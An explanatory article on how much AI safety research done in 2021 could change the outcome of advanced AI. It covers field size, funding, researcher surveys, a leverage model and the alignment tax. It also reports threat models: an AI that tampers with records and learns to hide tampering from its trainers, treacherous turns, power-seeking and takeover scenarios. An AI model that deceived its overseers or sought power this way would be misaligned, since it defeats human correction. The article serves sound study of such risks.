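# How much research done in 2021 could change the long-run outcome of advanced AI

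## AI and AI safety research in 2021

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through faults in the systems or through the ways people build and use them. By 2021, part of the field was studying advanced AI, systems that did not yet exist and would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. A few hundred people worked on that problem in companies, universities and small charities, while a far larger industry built increasingly capable systems. People in the field disagreed about whether safety research could affect how advanced AI turned out.

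### Large language models and scale

A large language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings called parameters, that developers train to predict the next word in a passage of text. The trained model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the passage. This procedure is not specific to any task. To get a translation, for example, a user can type a few English sentences with their French versions, add one more English sentence, and let the model continue.

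GPT-3, which the San Francisco company OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes for its predecessor, GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen sets of language problems, with at most a hundred or so worked examples in the prompt and no further training. It added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers 80% of the time, but got only about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit sums right. On analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam it scored 65%, where the average applicant had scored 57%. In the same study, about 80 Americans tried to tell its short news articles from human ones and were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

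GPT-3 also had clear weaknesses. Over longer passages it repeated itself, lost coherence and contradicted itself. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, it could not restore a word spelled backwards, and it did little better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. A software bug had also left some test material in the training text, and retraining would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues rescored the model on only the questions without overlap. Its scores on most tests hardly changed.

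For anyone forecasting AI, the way OpenAI had obtained these scores mattered more than the scores. GPT-3 was in its essentials a much larger GPT-2. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduced a chart of average accuracy over 42 tests, which rose steadily with the number of parameters, though Brown and colleagues had warned against treating that average as a rigorous measure. Kaplan and colleagues had described a tidier regularity in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and found that it fell along a predictable curve as parameters, data or computing power grew, provided that the other two were not holding the model back. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes laws of this type, whose usual form is:

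L(C) = L∞ + a · C^(−α)

Here C is the computing power (or the parameters, or the data), L∞ is a floor below which loss does not fall, a is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly loss falls toward the floor as C grows. In language models α is often small. If α is 0.05, for example, using ten times the computing power removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about a million times the computing power. Anyone who believed the curve in 2021 therefore had reason to expect steady improvement and steeply rising costs.

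The scaling law summarises experiments over a certain range and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses, is not a universal theorem. It also predicts loss, which is not the same as skill. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got two-digit sums right only about half the time, and nobody could have predicted from the loss curve that the full model would get them all right. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarised an October 2020 meeting at which researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities discussed GPT-3. One participant said that the growth in abilities "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", and several expected it to continue in much larger models. The participants still considered it an open question whether scale alone would bring causal reasoning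 or common sense.

### The developers and their money

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. In 2021 the two most prominent were OpenAI and DeepMind. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and became a hybrid with capped profits in 2019, the year Microsoft committed a billion dollars to it. DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, belonged to Google and had costs of around a billion dollars a year in the early 2020s. Other developers soon matched the size of their models. Before GPT-3, the largest comparable models had come from Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Participants in a meeting summarised by Tamkin and colleagues thought a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others reproduced its results, and they wanted the leaders to use that time to set norms for later developers.

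Open Philanthropy, the foundation that gave the most to AI safety, had tried to buy some influence over this race by granting OpenAI $30 million, less than a thirtieth of what Microsoft had committed. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021.

### The people who worked on safety

Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what the people responsible for it want. Even an ordinary language model can improve at the task its makers set and still not do what they wanted. A participant in the 2020 meeting pointed out that some models are trained to give all words equal weight, while people care much more about getting a person's age wrong than about misplacing a preposition.

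Technical safety research is work on getting highly capable AI systems to behave reliably well, and alignment is a large part of it. In a 2021 project, researchers at OpenAI studied the part of an image-recognition network that detects curves. They worked out what its individual neurons respond to, described in English how it works, and then rebuilt it by hand from the description. If people could do the same for the parts of a system that plan or deceive, they could check the system without relying on watching its behaviour.

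Strategy research covers intellectual work outside engineering: forecasting, philosophy, risk analysis, and the study of policy and institutions. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then in Oxford, studied the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. They wanted to see what the negotiations implied for controlling powerful AI.

Most of the work aimed at advanced AI came from a short list of groups.

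| Group | Founded | Main work around 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety team | 2015 (company) | Training models towards outputs that people rate highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF); helping people check long pieces of work, such as summaries of whole books |
| DeepMind's safety team | 2010 (company) | Formal models of the incentives that a learning system acquires, for instance to deceive |
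| Anthropic, San Francisco | 2021 | The inner workings and the behaviour of large language models |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Berkeley | 2000 | The mathematics of agents that reason and choose, much of it unpublished |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | Inferring what people want from what they do |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Long-run risks of many kinds; for AI, both strategy and technical work |
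| Redwood Research, Berkeley | 2021 | Keeping violence out of a language model's stories, as practice for stricter requirements |
| Alignment Research Center, Berkeley | 2021 | Getting a model to give true answers instead of the ones a person would expect |

Several of these groups were new or in upheaval. Much of OpenAI's safety team left around December 2020. Most of those who left founded Anthropic, while Paul Christiano, who also left, set up the Alignment Research Center. Some people had worked both on building powerful models and on making them safe. Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei, for example, had co-written the GPT-3 paper. Also in December 2020, MIRI announced that the research programme it had started in 2017 had been disappointing, and began to wind it down.

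Estimates of how many people work on AI safety depend heavily on who is counted. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) estimated that there were about 400 full-time equivalents at the end of 2022, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters did technical work and the rest did strategy research or advocacy. Hilton, who worked at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, counted only work aimed directly at existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He left out people still in training and most research on nearer harms such as bias.

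Hilton's figure combines three estimates. Staff lists in a public database gave a mean of 196 technical researchers, and a tally of organisations gave 267. An older estimate, which counted part of academic computer science as belonging to the field, gave 580 after adjustment. Hilton took the geometric mean and described the result as highly uncertain. His earlier estimate was 300, and he attributed the change to better counting rather than growth. Rougher figures from the time were lower, at about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. A reasonable estimate for 2021 is a few hundred people in all, though it could be wrong by a factor of two.

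Spending on AI safety is also hard to estimate. One estimate, based on Open Philanthropy's grant records, put spending by donors in the effective altruism movement at about $40 million in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for work on reducing AI risk in 2020. Among individual organizations, MIRI spent about $7.5 million in 2020, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI spent about $1.25 million in 2021. None of these figures fully accounts for the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, which the companies paid for themselves. Even the top of Ord's range is a twentieth of what Microsoft had committed to one AI developer.

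For the established groups, researchers able to do the work were harder to find than money, which was not obviously the main constraint. MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI each had enough reserves to last about five years or more, and Redwood Research had suggested that more funding would not increase its output much.

### What machine-learning researchers thought

Support for AI safety research extended beyond this small field. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They contacted 3,030 researchers, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority than it then had, compared with 49% in a similar survey in 2016.

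That rise is hard to interpret because the two surveys defined safety research differently. The 2016 survey defined it as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities, and its examples included long-term existential risks. Zhang and colleagues defined it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions, which most engineers would want anyway. On a separate question, their respondents rated aligning AI with human values as less important than the American public did. The 68% therefore shows broad support for making systems reliable, but is much weaker evidence of how many researchers shared the worry about advanced AI that motivated the groups in the table.

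Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and the survey may have under-represented industry researchers who build products. They answered in September and October 2019, before GPT-3 was released. Asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage each of 13 issues, they rated the risks of competition between the United States and China lowest, at 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.5 among the public. Zhang and colleagues caution that the question's wording may explain part of the gap, since a respondent could believe the risk is real but doubt that careful management would help. Even so, rivalry between states is one of the forces that, on some accounts, would determine the outcome of advanced AI whatever researchers did.

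### The question

In 2021, a few hundred people with tens of millions of dollars a year were trying to influence a technology that individual companies were investing billions in. Many machine-learning researchers sympathized with them, and they had colleagues inside the leading companies, but they did not control what those companies built or when they released it. Could their research change how advanced AI turned out, or would competition, states and institutions determine that regardless?

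GPT-3 got most four-digit sums wrong, but by late 2026 language models could write working software and solve olympiad-level mathematics problems.

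## What counts as leverage and how to estimate it

Leverage is how much a given amount of added work changes the expected long-run outcome. If ten more researchers working for a year would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 30% to 29.99%, their leverage is a hundredth of a percentage point per ten researcher-years. "Expected" means averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A project that will probably achieve nothing but has a 1% chance of preventing a disaster therefore counts a hundredth as much as one that is certain to prevent it.

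Work done in 2021 can change the long-run outcome only if its effects last. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) discuss the washing-out hypothesis, which holds that the expected differences between actions shrink with time until only near-term effects matter. Their answer relies on persistent states, which the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it had entered them. Human extinction is one. Control of civilisation by a superintelligent AI could be another, because such a system could copy itself and would not age. If an action shifts the odds between two persistent states, its effects do not wash out. Estimates of leverage therefore usually measure the outcome as a probability of catastrophe, though that measure ignores differences among tolerable futures.

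### Importance, total value and influence

A problem can be very important and still offer no leverage. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) models how much a society should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. In the model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: the size of the risk, the value people place on their remaining lives, and the elasticity of the risk, meaning the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%. Only the elasticity concerns leverage. In the main case, the risk is 1% over a decade, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's entire GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. If spending is only a fifth as effective, the best amount is zero, even though the risk and the value of the lives at stake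 are unchanged.

The value of all the work done so far in a field is a poor guide to the value of a little more. By 2012 NASA had spent $71 million on finding asteroids that might hit the Earth, and had tracked more than 90% of the nearby ones at least a kilometre across. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent searching for the largest remaining asteroids would do about 1/1,700 as much good as $100 spent on the original search. They thought returns had diminished much less in AI safety, and their argument depends on that. They were unsure whether the argument would still hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on the long-term future.

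Research can also be influential without changing the long-run outcome. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) split the value of a state of affairs into its average value per unit of time and how long it lasts. They use "contingency" for how much of the total depended on a particular decision. Suppose a research group invents a training method that every AI company adopts, but another group would have published it three months later. Despite their enormous influence on the industry, the inventors have had almost no effect on how advanced AI turns out unless those three months mattered. Participants in the 2020 meeting on GPT-3 thought rivals might catch up with a leading developer within months, so near-simultaneous discovery was a realistic possibility.

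### A simple model

The following formula brings these considerations together. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs.

gain = N × s × a × (1 − r) − h

The gain is how much one research programme reduces the probability of catastrophe. Leverage is the gain divided by the programme's cost. The last column of the table shows the value of each term that would make the gain zero if the other terms kept their example values.

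| Term | Meaning | Example | Zero gain at |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Chance of catastrophe from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| s | Added chance that the programme solves the problem | 0.01 | 0.0027 |
| a | Chance that developers adopt the solution | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| r | Chance that the result would have come in time anyway | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| h | Risk that the programme adds by speeding AI up | 0.0002 | 0.00075 |

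With the example values, the first part of the formula is 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00075. Subtracting h leaves a gain of 0.00055, or about one chance in 1,800 of averting a catastrophe, which would be a very large effect for a single programme. If the chance of adoption is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the first part shrinks to 0.00015 and the gain becomes −0.00005, so the programme makes the world slightly more dangerous. This happens even though the programme is just as likely to solve the problem, because it contributes to faster AI whether or not anyone uses the solution.

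Most of the disagreement in 2021 was about the values of these terms. People who saw research as the main lever thought *N* was large and good work could raise *s* well above zero. Those who expected the work to be done anyway, or better later, put *r* close to 1. Those who expected competition and institutions to decide the outcome assigned a low value to *a*, and some added that *N* leaves out disasters in which every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Those who thought the research of 2021 was too weak for the problem could accept a very high *N* but put *s* near zero.

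The formula multiplies averages, which is accurate only if the terms are unrelated, and they probably are not. Suppose AI developers are equally likely to turn out careful or careless. With careful developers, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 and the chance of adoption is 0.9. With careless developers, they are 0.5 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.5, as in the table. But most of the danger now comes from careless developers, who are unlikely to use the research, and calculating the two cases separately reduces the gain from 0.00055 to 0.00015. A similar problem affects s, because the worlds that most need a solution are likely to be those where the problem is hardest.

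Developers may also respond to safer methods by taking more risk, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. *Notes on risk compensation* models an AI lab that chooses how far to push its systems after seeing how much safety work exists. Depending on the assumptions, the lab's choice offsets part of the benefit, all of it, or more than all of it. If developers in the worked example offset half of the benefit, the gain would be 0.000175. If they offset all of it, only the harm h would remain.

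Competition can produce the same result even when everybody knows how to be safe. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a case in which researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and explain it to every relevant company and government. Years later, the companies' systems may be no safer, because the companies are competing on performance and safety still reduces it. A value of *a* close to 1 would therefore not be enough to show that a piece of research had reduced the risk.

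### What safety researchers thought in May 2021

The example value of N comes from *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term risks from AI. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI or Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied.

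Both questions were about the probability that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, but they specified different causes. In the question about research, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and in the question about intentions, it was AI systems not doing, or not optimising for, what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

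To show what he meant by enough research, Bensinger asked people to compare the real future with that of an otherwise similar world that had made a huge effort, not one that had simply been handed a perfect AI design. His example was 10,000 well-coordinated top researchers, running as simulated human minds on computers, who spend 200 subjective years on technical safety well before anyone builds AI with general human-level abilities. In this example, the simulation technology changes nothing else about the world.

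The median answer was 0.2 for research and 0.3 for intentions, and the means were about 0.3 and 0.4. Individual answers ranged from 0.02 to 0.98 on both questions. Of the 43 people who gave single numbers rather than ranges, 29 gave a higher probability for intentions, nine gave the same probability for both, and five gave a higher one for research.

The comments show why most respondents thought that even an enormous research effort would leave some of the danger in place. One respondent, who answered 0.26 for research and 0.66 for intentions, gave three reasons. The developer of the decisive system might apply a solution badly or not at all. Alignment might always reduce capability somewhat, so that competition would lead to disaster anyway. Or the problem might have no solution. In the model, the first two reasons lower a and the last lowers s. Another respondent, who answered 0.2 and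 0.5, thought that work on how AI is deployed was very important but did not count it as technical research. A third, who answered 0.2 and 0.9, thought that technical research was necessary but that a great many other things also needed a major effort.

One respondent answered 0.15 and 0.3, imagining that the 10,000 researchers would write a blueprint and hand it to developers who might not follow it. The two answers would have been practically the same if the researchers were to build the system themselves over the 200 years.

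Someone else answered 0.25 and 0.3 and thought the numbers had to be close, because a civilisation that stopped everything for a research project of that size would also be willing to accept less competitive AI systems, which would remove most of the risk. That is a reasonable view of such a civilisation, but it counts the benefits of patience as benefits of research, and Bensinger had tried to exclude them by holding the rest of the world fixed. Two of the five people who gave the higher number for research were thinking of benefits beyond alignment. One suggested that such a large effort might produce technical solutions to coordination failures, including failures that could lead to nuclear war.

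Respondents also interpreted the questions differently. In answering the one about research, one respondent included cases where enough research existed but developers ignored it, which others left out. The word "drastically" was vague as well. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger said he would count losing a tenth of all reachable galaxies as an existential catastrophe, while other participants preferred a definition on which very little of humanity's potential remains. Bensinger agreed that a numerical threshold would probably have been better, but thought it would matter little to anyone who expected a failure with advanced AI to destroy nearly all of the future's value.

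### Who answered

People choose to work on AI risk partly because they think the risk is high, so even a survey that reached everyone in the field would probably give a higher figure than a survey of AI researchers in general. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 leading AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from human-level machine intelligence was 5%. If N is 0.05 and the other terms keep their example values, the gain in the model is −0.000075, so the choice of whom to survey is enough to change the sign of the gain.

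The people who replied may also differ from those who did not. If the 73 or so who did not reply would have given a mean of 0.1 on the question about research, the mean for the whole group would be about 0.18. If they would have given 0.5, it would be about 0.42. Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they answered, and that his own job and known pessimism might have affected their answers. MIRI's staff were slightly overrepresented, at about 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. This still matters because the MIRI respondents gave a mean of 0.8 on the question about intentions, compared with 0.28 for those who named another employer.

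The survey is better evidence of how widely specialists disagreed than of the true level of risk. Even Bensinger, who knew many of these people, misjudged their views. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of the organisations would put the chance of a disaster from unsolved technical problems above 10%. On a similar question in 2021, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations (58%) did so.

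### From an enormous effort to one more researcher

The median of 0.2 is closer to an estimate of what would be gained by increasing safety research from the amount humanity would actually do to two million researcher-years than to the value of safety research itself. A few hundred people would need several thousand years to do that much work. Dividing 0.2 by two million gives an average of one in ten million per researcher-year, but there is no reason to think that every year of work contributes equally.

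The risk function that Jones uses makes the missing information easy to see. In slightly simplified notation it is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here x is the total effort, δ₀ is the risk with no effort at all, φ is the share of that risk that effort can remove, and α is how quickly effort removes it. Differentiating the function gives the leverage of a little more work:

−δ′(x) = α × [δ(x) − δ(∞)]

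The bracketed term is the risk that unlimited further work could still remove. The survey question about research asks for something close to this, but the survey contains no information about α.

Two people who both answer 0.2 can differ 15-fold on how much the next researcher-year would lower the risk. One thinks that progress would be slow and steady, and that removing 99% of the removable risk would take the whole two million researcher-years. On this function, the next researcher-year lowers the risk by about one in two million. The other thinks that early work matters most, and that the first 20,000 researcher-years would remove half of the removable risk, so the next one lowers the risk by about one in 140,000. The function cannot represent some views. If the problem can be solved only by a long programme that nobody has begun, or only after some insight about systems that do not yet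 exist, the next researcher-year may be worth nothing even though the full effort would be worth a great deal.

Jones assumes the effectiveness of spending rather than estimating it. In each of his 10 million simulations, he draws the effectiveness, the size of the risk and several other quantities at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year across the simulations and is zero in about a third of them. This spending covers every means of reducing the risk, so a donor cannot use the result to choose between research, regulation and other options.

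### Which catastrophe the research would prevent

A programme's chance of success also depends on what kind of disaster is coming. An earlier survey, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), was run in August 2020 and drew replies from 75 of the 135 researchers in AI safety and governance who received it. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause.

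| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and these fail catastrophically once they are capable enough |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue measurable targets instead of what people care about, and humanity gradually loses influence over the future |
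| War | Developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war |

The median probability for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Their median confidence in their answers was low, at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

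The median respondent put 50% in total on the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. These are roughly the disasters that N covers, so a model built on N leaves out about half of what this group was worried about. Spreading the danger over several scenarios also lowers the value of research that addresses only one of them. If the programme in the worked example helped in just one of the three, and each made up a third of N, its gain would fall from 0.00055 to 0.00005.

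One reader used the medians to work out priorities and concluded that work on cooperation would be only about half as important as work on hard alignment problems. Carlier and colleagues replied that they doubted their results could support this, because the respondents were very unsure, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work could reduce several risks at once. Better cooperation, for example, might make both war and misaligned AI less likely. Carlier and colleagues thought it more useful to compare specific plans.

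Respondents to the questionnaire also estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, first overall and then supposing that AI safety and governance got no further money or work from the effective altruism movement and related intellectual communities. The median rose from 10% to 25%, and the mean from 23% to 32%. The difference roughly measures how much respondents expected that money and work to reduce the risk, but many of them belonged to the movement and were in effect judging their own usefulness. Even taken at face value, the difference covers all of the community's future work, including governance, so the next researcher's share could be large or negligible.

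### A figure per dollar

Greaves and MacAskill estimated the effect of added work in 2021. They assumed at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two, each $1 billion reduces the risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. They meant this as a very cautious lower bound. The spending could go to policy work as well as technical research.

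The worked example is far more optimistic than the lower bound. If its programme costs $10 million, $1 billion would fund a hundred such programmes. If each did as well as the last, together they would lower the risk by 5.5 percentage points, which is 5,500 times the lower bound. The example assumes that catastrophe is 300 times more likely and that a hundredth of the money buys the same 1% chance of success. Those two differences alone would make its estimate 30,000 times the lower bound, but the allowances for adoption, duplication and faster AI reduce that to 5,500.

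Surveys and arguments could narrow the gap between estimates of the chance of catastrophe. They were much less useful for estimating the other 1%, the share of catastrophes that a given sum would prevent. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that there was "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and their 1% is a judgement, as is the 1% in the worked example.

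## The case that research is the main lever

People who saw research as one of the best ways to improve the outcome of advanced AI relied on four claims: the technical problem is real and unsolved, very few people work on it, others can copy a solution cheaply once somebody finds it, and the companies that build advanced AI will use a method that works and costs them little. If all four are true, a small team could make every developer's systems safer for little more than its own salaries.

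### A problem that ordinary fixes might not solve

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy examined the main argument for worrying about misaligned AI. The argument is that agents much more intelligent than people would be dangerous if they had the wrong objectives, because gaining power over humans would help them achieve almost any objective.

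In an interview for the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), Paul Christiano explained why he doubted that developers would notice and correct bad behaviour long before their systems became dangerous. Suppose a company trains an AI system to run its warehouses and rewards it when the delivery records look good. The system discovers that it can alter the records. The company catches it and adds the episode to the training data as an example of bad behaviour. The system may now learn either of two lessons that fit everything the company has seen. One is to concentrate on deliveries. The other is that tampering goes badly only when it ends up in the training data, and that next time the system should prevent this.

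Christiano expected developers to respond to such incidents by judging their systems over longer periods, such as a month instead of a week. That would fix every failure they had observed, and the systems could do valuable work for years. The remaining danger would be a deception longer or more elaborate than any before it, perhaps one that gave AI systems permanent control of the records. He knew of no long-term plan for building aligned AI as its abilities kept growing. Every plan he had seen relied on learning something important along the way.

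This shows that a disaster is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. Christiano guessed that alignment failures made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He attributed only about half of the risk from the early transition to AI to misalignment, so even a complete technical solution would have left much of that risk in place. Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, was more pessimistic about the default path. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), she concluded that AI would probably take over if developers trained one powerful model on many kinds of task using human feedback and took no specific steps to prevent it.

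### Few people, and results that others can copy

The few hundred people in the field were spread over many problems. Cotra thought a field could be too small for newcomers to do well in it. If almost nobody works in an area, a beginner has no mentor, and an experienced researcher has nobody to hire and no audience able to act on the results. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), she guessed that practical alignment work was still near the stage where each new person made the others more productive. In the asteroid search, by contrast, the first money did most of the good.

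Cotra's example of what one person could do was a project Christiano led at OpenAI, published in 2020, which used human feedback to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. She thought that without him it would quite likely have taken another year or so for anyone to publish work of similar scale and quality. Speeding up the work by a year is a modest effect unless the extra time lets researchers find something else before it is too late.

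A company that reads about a training method can copy it without repeating the failed experiments that led to it. Applying the method to an existing model is also far cheaper than training a new model. But much of what makes a method work cannot be written as a formula. Cotra expected success with human feedback to depend on details such as how companies choose and train the people who give ratings, how they word the questions, and how they combine conflicting answers. This is partly why she wanted researchers to develop good tools and habits early. It is also why the third claim holds better for a published algorithm than for a team's skill.

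### Solving real problems one at a time

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended the work he did on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. His strategy was to build the simplest method that might work, find out where it failed, and then work on the failure. He had expected since 2015 that simple versions would run into trouble, because people cannot always tell whether an action will have good consequences. A system might also behave well until people can no longer stop it and then act against them (a "treacherous turn").

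Before 2017, however, most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so these deeper problems did not interest them. When nobody has made a method work at all, it is hard to persuade people to work on how it will eventually fail, and hard to check whether the predicted failure is real.

The Reddit project shows how this can work. Christiano's team trained one model to predict which summaries people would prefer, and a second to write summaries that the first would score highly. When they optimised too hard for the score, the summaries became repetitive and sometimes offensive, so the team penalised the second model for straying too far from the human examples. Nobody could have studied that failure in a real language model without first building the predictor. More ambitious proposals use the same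 parts. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and researchers still need a way to train the systems on the judge's decisions, which are expensive to collect.

Christiano also thought building things trained people to build the next ones. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano thought this showed inexperience with getting things to work, since engineers can build complicated systems in small steps if they get feedback at each one. He worried that alignment researchers who avoided anything useful to industry might end up doing no engineering, and would then struggle to put even a good idea into practice.

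He wrote this defence after RLHF had succeeded, but he seems to have held a similar view in 2021. Cotra reported then that he considered this kind of work among the best that large numbers of people could do, although he thought theory was a better use of his own time and had left OpenAI to pursue it.

The strategy needs time between the first serious failures and the fatal one. Christiano's best guess was that one to five years would separate AI that doubled human productivity from AI that made human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that this would take only a month. Researchers could find and fix several problems in turn over five years, but in a month they would have to rely mostly on work they had already done.

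### How the alignment tax works

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. As markovial and Dakara explain on the Alignment Forum, a developer that faces no tax has no reason to deploy an unaligned system, while one that faces the maximum tax must choose between an unaligned system and no AI. They expect reality to lie somewhere in between. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *alignment tax* credits Christiano with distinguishing between getting developers to accept the tax, by persuasion or agreement, and reducing it. Reducing it depends mostly on technical research.

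The size of the tax matters so much because of competition. Christiano told Filan that he wanted aligned AI to be as effective as any other AI, and that Yudkowsky cared much less about this. Christiano worried about a company whose AI produces advice that is especially likely both to be profitable and to lead to disaster, for reasons nobody there understands. If the company ignores the advice, its competitors can take the profit. The people willing to accept the danger then end up running the most successful companies.

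An invented example shows how research can change the decision. Two rival firms each earn $100 million a year from AI systems that may be misaligned. Each firm estimates its own losses from the danger at $10 million a year, including lawsuits, bad publicity and staff unease. An aligned system removes these losses but costs more to run. If only one firm switches to an aligned system, the other takes customers from it worth twice the extra running cost. The table shows the resulting value to a firm in millions of dollars a year.

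| Extra cost of alignment | Both firms align | Neither aligns | The only firm to align | Its unaligned rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 88 | 90 | 64 | 114 |
| 6 | 94 | 90 | 82 | 102 |
| 3 | 97 | 90 | 91 | 96 |

If aligning costs an extra $12 million, both firms prefer to stay unaligned. At $6 million, both would be better off if both aligned, but neither will do it alone. If its rival aligns, a firm gets 102 by staying unaligned and 94 by aligning. If its rival does not, it gets 90 by staying unaligned and 82 by aligning. At this cost, the firms need a law or an enforceable agreement. At $3 million, aligning is the better choice whatever the rival does, by 97 to 96 if the rival aligns and by 91 to 90 if it does not. Researchers who cut the cost from $6 million to $3 million change what both firms do, without any law or agreement. Cutting it from $12 million to $6 million changes neither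 firm's decision, but it makes an agreement worth having.

The $10 million covers only a firm's own expected losses, and the harm to everyone else could be far greater. A firm that saw no danger would refuse to pay even a small tax, so researchers can also change a firm's decision by demonstrating the danger. If alignment cost an extra $6 million, a firm would choose to align its system on its own once it expected an unaligned one to lose it more than $18 million a year.

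### Practising on "narrowly superhuman" models

In March 2021, Cotra proposed that researchers practise on "narrowly superhuman" models, meaning models that could already do better than some group of people at a particular task. GPT-3, for example, had learned from a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and she thought it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But OpenAI had trained it to continue text, so it tended to answer questions about illness as a random internet user might. Researchers would need to work out how people who knew less about illness than the model could get its best advice and recognise it.

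She was interested in what she called fuzzy tasks, where nobody can write a simple program to score the result. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human, but it was a poor test case because the rules of the game determine who has won, and that is enough to train it. Making a model larger did not count either, because the aim was to get more out of a model of a given size.

Her main suggestion was "sandwiching", in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, researchers could first train a model to translate between English and French with feedback from people fluent in both languages, and measure how well it does. They would then try to match that result using people who are fluent in only one of the languages and have, at most, a dictionary for the other. They might divide the work into small pieces, train a second model to explain difficult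 phrases, or find better ways of separating good judgements from mistakes. The hope is that methods which let beginners supervise a model as well as experts can would later let experts supervise a model that knows more than they do.

This work had only recently become possible. Until about 2019, researchers had no access to models that could beat people at fuzzy tasks. By 2021 they could start from an existing model. Cotra thought that a good software engineer could retrain in six to twelve months and begin contributing, and that funders would find the results easier to judge than those of theoretical work. She also thought that alignment work of this kind could make up a constant share of all machine-learning activity, perhaps 1% or 5%, because there would be new tasks to align each new model to.

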